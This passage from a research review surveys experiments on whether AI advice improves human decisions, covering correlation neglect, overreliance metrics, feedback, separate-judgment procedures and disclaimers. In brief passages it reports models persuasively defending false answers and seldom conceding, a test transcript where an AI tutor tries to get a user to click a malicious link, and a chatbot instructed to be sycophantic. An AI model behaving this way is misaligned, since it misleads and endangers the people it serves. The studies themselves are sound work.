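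People may gain more when they can talk to the AI. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed ChatBench, a dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, both alone and in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and Llama alone 39%, yet working with Llama raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 points.

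People improved even on questions that the model, working alone, got right in no more than half of its separate test attempts. Conversation multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 on these questions and by 4.1 on the others. Someone with a 50% chance of being right alone would therefore have a 69% chance on these questions and an 80% chance on the others. Riedl and Weidmann take this as evidence that people and AI can work out answers together, which people in the older experiment could not do because they only read the advice.

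However, the test attempts may understate how often the model gave people the right answer. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, used part of the same dataset and kept only cases in which the AI gave a definite answer. They put Llama's accuracy at 78.7%, twice Riedl and Weidmann's figure. Part of that gap comes from the selection of cases, but Llama may well have given the right answer in many conversations about questions it supposedly couldn't solve. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that test accuracy is only a proxy for what the AI contributed to a conversation. A stronger test would score the AI's replies in the conversations themselves and look only at those in which it never gave the right answer.

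The ChatBench data also provide evidence about whether people trust a weaker AI less. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people gave up a right answer on 10% of the questions GPT-4o got wrong and 13% of those Llama got wrong. People gave up more right answers overall with Llama, mainly because it was wrong more often. The similar rates somewhat support the assumption that physicians would respond to a less accurate AI much as they did to the one they had.

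### Better than a person, or better than the AI?

A study that compares assisted people only with unaided people can report a large gain even when the AI alone would have done better than the assisted people. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

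In one of these experiments, which used the hotel-review task, people alone spotted fakes with 55% accuracy, people with AI reached 69%, and the AI alone reached 73%. The advice improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. On a bird-identification task in the same study, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Both results fit the wider pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found, in which combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

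They also found signs of publication bias in the comparison with people alone, but not in the comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone. Experiments in which AI failed to help people may have been less likely to be published, so the 0.64 figure could be too high. Most of the literature they searched predates chatbot advice, and results differed greatly between experiments, which the averages don't show.

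Even when researchers report the AI's own accuracy, how they measure it can affect whether a dataset appears to show complementarity. Riedl and Weidmann measured GPT-4o's accuracy on the ChatBench questions at 71% and found that people working with it did better. Kong and colleagues used the same dataset but measured GPT-4o's accuracy at 88.4% on the cases they kept, higher than the 85.1% that people achieved with its help.

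It is still right to compare people who have AI advice with unaided people when a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. AI alone also does not always make better decisions than a person. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2025) compared a judge alone, a judge with AI advice, and AI alone in a randomized trial of a risk-assessment tool for bail. The tool's recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the tool or with a language model would have made them less accurate.

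### How a better AI can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a doctor reads a blood test and concludes that a patient probably has diabetes, and an AI that has read the same test agrees. The agreement adds little because both opinions rest on the same evidence. A doctor who takes it as independent confirmation counts the test twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

Kong and colleagues built a mathematical model of it for decisions with two possible answers. In the model, a person adds the AI's evidence to their own and picks the answer that the total favours. Trust (t) is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning full weight. Overlap (v) is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If h is the strength of the person's evidence and s the strength of the AI's, a person who ignores the overlap has an accuracy of

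Φ[(h + t × s) ÷ √(2 × (h + t² × s + 2 × t × v × s))]

where Φ is the function that converts a score on the normal curve into a probability. The last term under the root is the penalty for double counting. More overlap increases the penalty without adding any information.

The table applies this formula to someone who is right 76% of the time alone and gives the AI's evidence full weight.

| AI's own accuracy | Person with AI, 90% overlap | Person with AI, 30% overlap |
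|---|---|---|
| 50.0% (no information) | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 64.7% | 75.1% | 77.4% |
| 73.6% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| 77.1% | 76.9% | 81.4% |

With 90% overlap, improving the AI from useless to 64.7% accurate makes the person slightly less accurate, because they gain more false confirmation than new information. The AI has to reach 73.6% before it stops lowering the person's accuracy, and at 77.1% it is more accurate alone than with the person. With 30% overlap, every improvement in the AI makes the person more accurate. An AI that provides information people miss can therefore be more useful than an equally accurate one that repeats what they already know.

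The harm in this example is less than one percentage point, and people may seldom meet the conditions for it. In the model, a weak AI makes such a person worse only if overlap exceeds 1 − t/2, which is 50% at full trust (t = 1). Kong and colleagues estimate that people in ChatBench gave the AI's evidence only 28.5% of its proper weight, which would raise the threshold to about 86%. They estimate actual overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. Their data also rule out the extreme case in which people ignore overlap completely. The bigger problem in that dataset was that people trusted GPT-4o too little. They followed it on 70% of disagreements, and a simulated rule that followed it on 92% would have raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, a rule built the same way did worse than the people.

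### Second looks, familiar questions and selected cases

People who answer alone and then answer again after seeing advice also get a second chance to think. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this from the effect of the AI, because no group reconsidered its answers without it. Their counts suggest that reconsidering contributed little. In the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and the AI's advice were both wrong, no physician found the right answer on the second attempt, although the wrong advice may have distracted them. In ChatBench, some participants did a second round alone before using the AI and did slightly worse, probably from fatigue.

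Access to information is a more plausible source of inflation in the dermatology study. The researchers told physicians not to consult textbooks or colleagues, so part of the gain may have come from reading the AI's source passages, which they might also have found through an ordinary search.

The questions came from public collections of exam questions, which the model may have seen in training. To check for this, Chanda and colleagues tested the AI without physicians on questions written from case reports first published after every model they tested had been trained. The version physicians used was right on about 86% of the eligible public questions, while another version built on the same model was right on 62.2% of the new ones. Familiarity can't explain the whole difference, since the new questions required a written answer instead of a choice from a list. Still, if physicians had used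 an AI that was right 62.2% of the time, the earlier formula would predict a gain of only about three points.

Medical studies often include a far higher share of sick patients than a doctor would normally see, because otherwise the studies would need thousands of cases to test whether doctors find the disease. AI advice might, for example, help doctors find 85% of cancers instead of 70%, but also raise the rate of false alarms among healthy patients from 10% to 15%.

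| Share of patients with cancer | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% | 85.0% | +5.0 points |
| 1% | 89.8% | 85.0% | −4.8 points |

The doctors behave identically in both rows, yet the AI appears helpful in one and harmful in the other. Even though accuracy drops in the second row, the AI may still be worth using, since missing a cancer is usually worse than a false alarm. Including too many sick patients can also hide a benefit. In the experiment where laypeople judged photographs of moles, half the photographs showed melanomas, but the AI helped mainly with the harmless moles. A more realistic mix, with fewer melanomas, would have made the average gain larger.

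Reporting only the share of disease found can also inflate accuracy gains, because a doctor who flags everything scores 100%. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (Singh, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) reviewed seven studies of radiologists looking for small lung growths on CT scans. Radiologists found 39% more growths with AI. False alarms also rose in four of the five studies that counted them, but most of those studies didn't report enough detail to calculate an average increase.

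The same review shows how a gain can look more certain than it is. In all seven studies, the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI. If ten radiologists read the same 50 scans, their 500 readings are not independent, because a growth that one of them misses is often hard for the others to see too. With a correlation of 0.3 between readings of the same scan, those 500 readings carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. None of the studies reported the figures needed to correct for this, so Singh and colleagues warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

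Forcing people to answer can hide new mistakes. Suppose someone judging 100 yes-or-no questions knows 60 of the answers and has no idea about the other 40. The person always follows the advice of an AI that is right on 80% of those 40.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, must answer | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Alone, may decline | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| With AI | 92 | 8 | 0 |

The AI eliminates 12 mistakes if everyone must answer. If people may decline, it adds 32 right answers but also eight mistakes that they would not have made alone. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens after someone declines. A doctor might order another test, and then declining is often the better decision. The physicians in the dermatology study had to answer every question, so the study can't show how often they would have preferred to look something up.

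### Designs that exaggerate harm

Marcoccia and colleagues used an adviser that was almost always wrong. With such an adviser, nearly every increase in reliance lowers accuracy, just as it raises accuracy when the AI is always right. Both designs can show how readily people follow advice, but not whether following it is a good policy in everyday use.

Long sessions may also make people careless. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 participants to identify people's occupations from 50 short biographies. An AI suggested an answer for each biography and was wrong on exactly one in every block of five. Among participants who did all 50 in one sitting, agreement with the wrong suggestions rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. These participants also spent less and less time on each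 biography.

Either tiredness or growing trust in an AI that was usually right could explain this. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues had other participants do the blocks in ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. Overall, these participants relied on wrong suggestions no less. Some complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been just as tiring. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, people became more resistant to wrong answers over ten questions, about half of which came with misleading advice. People can therefore learn to trust or distrust an AI over a long session, depending on the advice they get.

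Participants in most experiments also never learn whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers reviewed by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten included a condition in which people saw the correct answer after each case. The typical experiment had a single session of 30 cases and no practice.

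Among experiments that explained the AI's advice, people with AI did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone or AI alone when they got no feedback, and 0.30 better when they did. The second estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be slightly negative. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues can't rule out that the experiments with feedback differed in other ways. Many real decisions lack quick feedback, and for those the experiments without feedback may be more realistic.

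Researchers may also fault people for mistakes they could not have avoided. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain has decided sensibly even if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should judge decisions against the best choice a perfectly rational person could make with the same information, rather than against the outcome. Participants therefore need to know how their answers will be scored and have enough information to work out how likely each outcome is.

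Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as overreliance. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, and three of those did so only in some conditions.

The usual measure of overreliance, the share of an AI's wrong answers that a person accepts, can count reasonable decisions as overreliance. If an AI is right 80% of the time and a person has no other useful information, the best policy is to follow it every time. That person accepts all of its wrong answers and so scores 100% on overreliance, even though every decision was reasonable. In the student-prediction task used by Marusich and colleagues, the profiles did not contain enough information to determine whether a student had passed, so some of the wrong predictions that people accepted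 were probably the best guess available.

The criticism applies to claims that people decided badly, not to comparisons between randomly assigned groups. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 18 points, those decisions are worse whether or not anyone is to blame. Hullman and colleagues accept that such a study can show that the AI changed people's accuracy, but it can't establish that those who followed the AI were biased or careless. Making them more suspicious of the AI could lower their accuracy.

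## What helps people tell right advice from wrong?

Feedback helps people learn which AI to trust, but few methods help them tell which of its answers are right. Disclaimers and highlighting often reduce overreliance by making people follow the AI less, so people may also reject good advice. Having a person and an AI judge each case separately improves accuracy more reliably, but mostly because it makes more use of an AI that is usually right.

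A remedy can reduce overreliance (following wrong advice) without improving discernment, the gap between how often people follow right and wrong advice. Suppose people follow 80% of an AI's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, and a warning lowers these rates to 60% and 40%. Overreliance falls by a third, but discernment stays at 20 percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, people's accuracy drops from 72% to 60%.

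### Feedback and the adviser's record

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues ran four experiments with two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered alone, then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. The adviser established a track record on the first four by arguing for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always contradicted the participant. Only some participants were told the correct answer after each discussion.

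The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or none. Some students chatted with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, and others saw a one-line hint that named an answer without giving a reason. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advice always supported a wrong answer. The table shows how many students gave up their right answer.

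| Adviser's record | Chat, feedback | Chat, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right four times | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Wrong four times | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, students followed the adviser with the good record far more often. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference (38% versus 48%, a gap that could easily be due to chance).

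Among students who had a reliable adviser and feedback, 67% gave up a right answer to follow the adviser's wrong advice, compared with 38% of those who had the same adviser but no feedback. Trusting an adviser that has just been right four times is reasonable, but it makes people more likely to follow it when it is wrong. Feedback helped students tell better advisers from worse ones, but it didn't help them recognise a good adviser's error.

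The first experiment had the same limitation. All 123 students got feedback, and they had little confidence about the fifth question. They followed the adviser 95% of the time if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half the time and 61% if it had always been wrong. But they accepted its answer on the fifth question slightly more often when it was wrong (82%) than when it was right (76%), though this difference could be due to chance. Their accuracy on that question was 51% before the discussion and 47% after.

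Students who had seen the adviser fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but most still followed its advice. Participants in these experiments were not paid for right answers. Paying them might have made them more careful, as it did to some extent in the film-question experiments.

Chatting persuaded more people than hints did, but the adviser's record had a similar effect in both cases. People may therefore be learning how often an adviser is right, rather than trusting it more because they talked with it.

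A good record increased agreement with human advisers less than it did with AI. In the fourth experiment, 263 people got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, and all received feedback. Across the five questions, they ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. On the fifth question, agreement with the AI was 90% if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that advisers arguing for a right answer they didn't understand may have undermined it with bad explanations, such as one adviser's claim that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity".

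Feedback might help people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones if the AI shows its confidence in each answer. Unlike an adviser's overall record, a confidence score can differ from one answer to the next. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants judged whether an AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct. They learned to adjust for misleading confidence scores.

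### Is the truth easier to argue for?

If true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, people could discover an AI's mistakes by discussing its claims. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions where people couldn't tell from the AI's record whether it was right. When the AI disagreed with someone on these questions, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was right and 71% of the time if it was wrong.

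Most of this ten-point advantage came from people who were already confident. The estimated advantage was about one point for someone 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for someone 90% sure. But confidence is an unreliable protection, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, where the advantage nearly disappears.

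The advantage appeared in conversations but not with one-line hints, so hearing the argument seems to matter. In the fourth experiment, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true claims and 33% with false ones, while the AI succeeded 78% of the time with true claims and 63% with false ones. The AI's smaller gap might mean it defends falsehoods more skilfully, but the difference between the gaps was not statistically significant.

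Arguing back rarely made the AI admit it was wrong. When the models had to argue for a false answer, they abandoned it in 8% of conversations, and GPT-5 never did. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were not detectably harder to persuade.

### Judging separately

Another approach is to stop asking people to evaluate the AI's advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree:

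1. A person and an AI judge the same case separately.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice and breaks the tie.

This amounts to a majority vote in which the third voter takes part only when needed. If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, then:

accuracy = (h × a) + (h × (1 − a) × h) + ((1 − h) × a × h)

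The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. If people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 82.6% of the time.

The researchers simulated the procedure rather than having people use it. They recombined more than 41,000 decisions from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. In the simulation, the procedure beat ordinary AI advice on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by 4.45 points overall.

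The next table shows what happened when the AI disagreed with the first person. In the advice column, that person decided whether to switch, and in the other column, the second person decided.

| | AI advice | Separate judgments |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: its answer prevailed | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: its answer prevailed | 20% | 53% |
| Discernment in these cases | 14 points | 18 points |

Separate judgments kept twice as many of the AI's right answers but also kept far more of its wrong ones, and people became barely better at telling right advice from wrong. The procedure improved overall accuracy mainly because it led people to side with the AI more often, and the AI was right 77% of the time. Compared with AI advice, separate judgments were 10.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the procedure would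 stop helping if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time.

Tie-breakers rejected only 47% of the AI's wrong answers, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The formula assumes this doesn't happen, so it can overstate the benefit.

The comparison also favours separate judgments because they draw on two people, while AI advice draws on only one. A fairer test would let an advised person who disagrees with the AI consult a colleague. Real tie-breakers might also behave differently from those in the simulation, since they would know the case had already caused a disagreement.

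The second person's skill matters a great deal. When one of the weaker performers broke ties, separate judgments did one to three points worse than AI advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving this role for the most experienced people. They also made 16 comparisons between the procedure and advice that included explanations. The procedure was clearly better in 11 and worse in three. All three used the hotel-review task, where people alone were right only 51% of the time.

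Some of the medical studies asked people to answer before they saw the AI's advice. This keeps the advice from influencing their first judgment, but the same people must then decide whether to abandon that judgment.

### Two answers or smaller questions

An AI could also show uncertainty by offering two possible answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 122 questions on which GPT-5 mini had relatively low confidence. The questions covered reading comprehension, fact-finding, advanced science and spotting deceptive behaviour by an AI assistant. One group saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

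With another group, the model split each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and asked a person in the group for help with the rest. It then combined the results into a final answer.

| | No AI suggestions | Two answers | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | 26.3% |
| Accuracy when the AI alone was right | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| Accuracy when the AI alone was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

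Showing people two AI answers raised their accuracy to about the AI's own level of 37.7%, but the gain was significant only on questions the AI got right by itself. People adopted a suggestion 77% of the time on those questions and 61% of the time on questions the AI got wrong. They tended to fix on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. No group saw just one answer, so it is unclear from this study whether offering two helped people tell right advice from wrong.

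Splitting a question into subtasks helped when the subtasks could be answered independently. The majority answer was right 55% of the time with subtasks and 45% without AI suggestions on fact-finding questions, and 62.5% versus 37.5% on questions about long stories. But with subtasks, the majority answer was wrong on all 17 questions about deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model created subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. These results are better evidence of how the method can fail than of its failure rate, because most come from 20 questions or fewer.

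Xu and colleagues also tried using people's answers only where the AI's confidence was low or people's confidence was higher. Across 952 questions, this raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to at most 69.3%. The AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions, and the confidence scores were poor at identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

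### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Designers can also keep the AI's answer the same and change what surrounds it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared three such changes in an experiment with 400 Americans. Participants answered two LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the LSAT questions was equally likely to be right or wrong.

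Some participants saw the ordinary advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Others saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. A third group saw reasoning that pointed to an answer without stating it. The results below cover only LSAT questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Advice | Followed wrong advice (overreliance) | Rejected right advice (underreliance) | Discernment |
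|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 34% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 38% | 48% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 37% | 42% | 21 points |

All three changes reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer did so without increasing underreliance. It was also the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice people followed (p = 0.04). This result is encouraging but weak evidence, because it is based on two questions and is one of several comparisons. None of the changes significantly affected accuracy.

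With the jars, none of the changes significantly improved that ratio, not even the disclaimer. When the AI left its answer unstated, people had to do the last calculation themselves. They moved more than halfway towards the AI's estimate 45% of the time, whether or not following it would have helped.

The disclaimer was the simplest change and took the least time. People spent about as long on advice with a disclaimer as on ordinary advice, but significantly longer on advice with highlighted text. When the jar advice didn't state the answer, the time they spent on it, relative to their first attempt, nearly doubled. So extra time and effort didn't guarantee better judgment.

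On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice than after they judged the advice correctly. The disclaimer was the only condition in which following wrong advice raised confidence significantly less than following right advice.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them. Highlighting uncertain words in the AI's answers made people agree with it more often. Showing its uncertainty about the whole answer or about each step of its reasoning did not increase agreement, but made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw uncertainty for each step also did fewer web searches and checked fewer links, so they may have used the scores in place of fact-checking. None of the displays reliably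 improved accuracy.

Highlighting usually shows how likely the model was to choose a particular word. A model may assign a low probability to a word in a true statement because a synonym would also fit, and it may assign high probabilities to the words in a false statement. Readers who use the colours to judge the facts could therefore check the wrong parts.

### What each remedy costs, and where it fails

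| Remedy | Main cost | Where it can't work well |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Finding the right answer and reporting it promptly | Outcomes that are late, unclear or never known |
| Separate judgments | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases | Tasks on which people do little better than chance |
| Two likeliest answers | A little more reading | Questions where both answers are wrong |
| Subtasks | About nine subtasks per question, two of them for a person | Questions that someone has to judge as a whole |
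| Disclaimer | Almost no time | Long-term use, if people learn to ignore it |
| Highlighting | More time, and lower ratings of the advice | Errors that the model states without hesitation |
| Leaving the answer unstated | The most time | Tasks where working out the answer is too much effort |

Collecting separate judgments adds work where one person currently decides with AI advice. But it takes 28% to 44% fewer human judgments than a majority vote among people and is up to ten points more accurate, according to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026). A clinic where several doctors already read each scan could therefore save money, while a clinic with only one doctor would need to find another.

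A disclaimer is so easy to add that even a small benefit could justify it. However, Bo and colleagues warn that people who see the same message every day may stop noticing it. Their participants saw it only a few times, in a session of about ten minutes. Prompts to reflect and statements of the AI's error rate are similarly easy to add, but they have had mixed results.

Feedback has the strongest evidence for teaching people which AI to trust, but outside a laboratory it often comes late or never. Even quick feedback can be hard to interpret. A job application could fail because of the AI's advice, the applicant's experience or a stronger competitor. Organisations could let staff practise on old cases with known outcomes to learn how often the AI is wrong. What they learned would no longer hold if the AI changed or the new cases were harder, and it wouldn't show them which new answers were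 wrong.

Some questions, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, never get a definite answer. If people and an AI judge such a question separately, their answers can show whether they agree, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Warning labels can still be used because they don't require anyone to know the answer. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested them with 2,610 people who discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as justified.

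A label saying that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong slightly reduced their trust in it. The label did not detectably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It may still have helped a little, but people's lower trust in the chatbot did not mean that they had escaped its influence.
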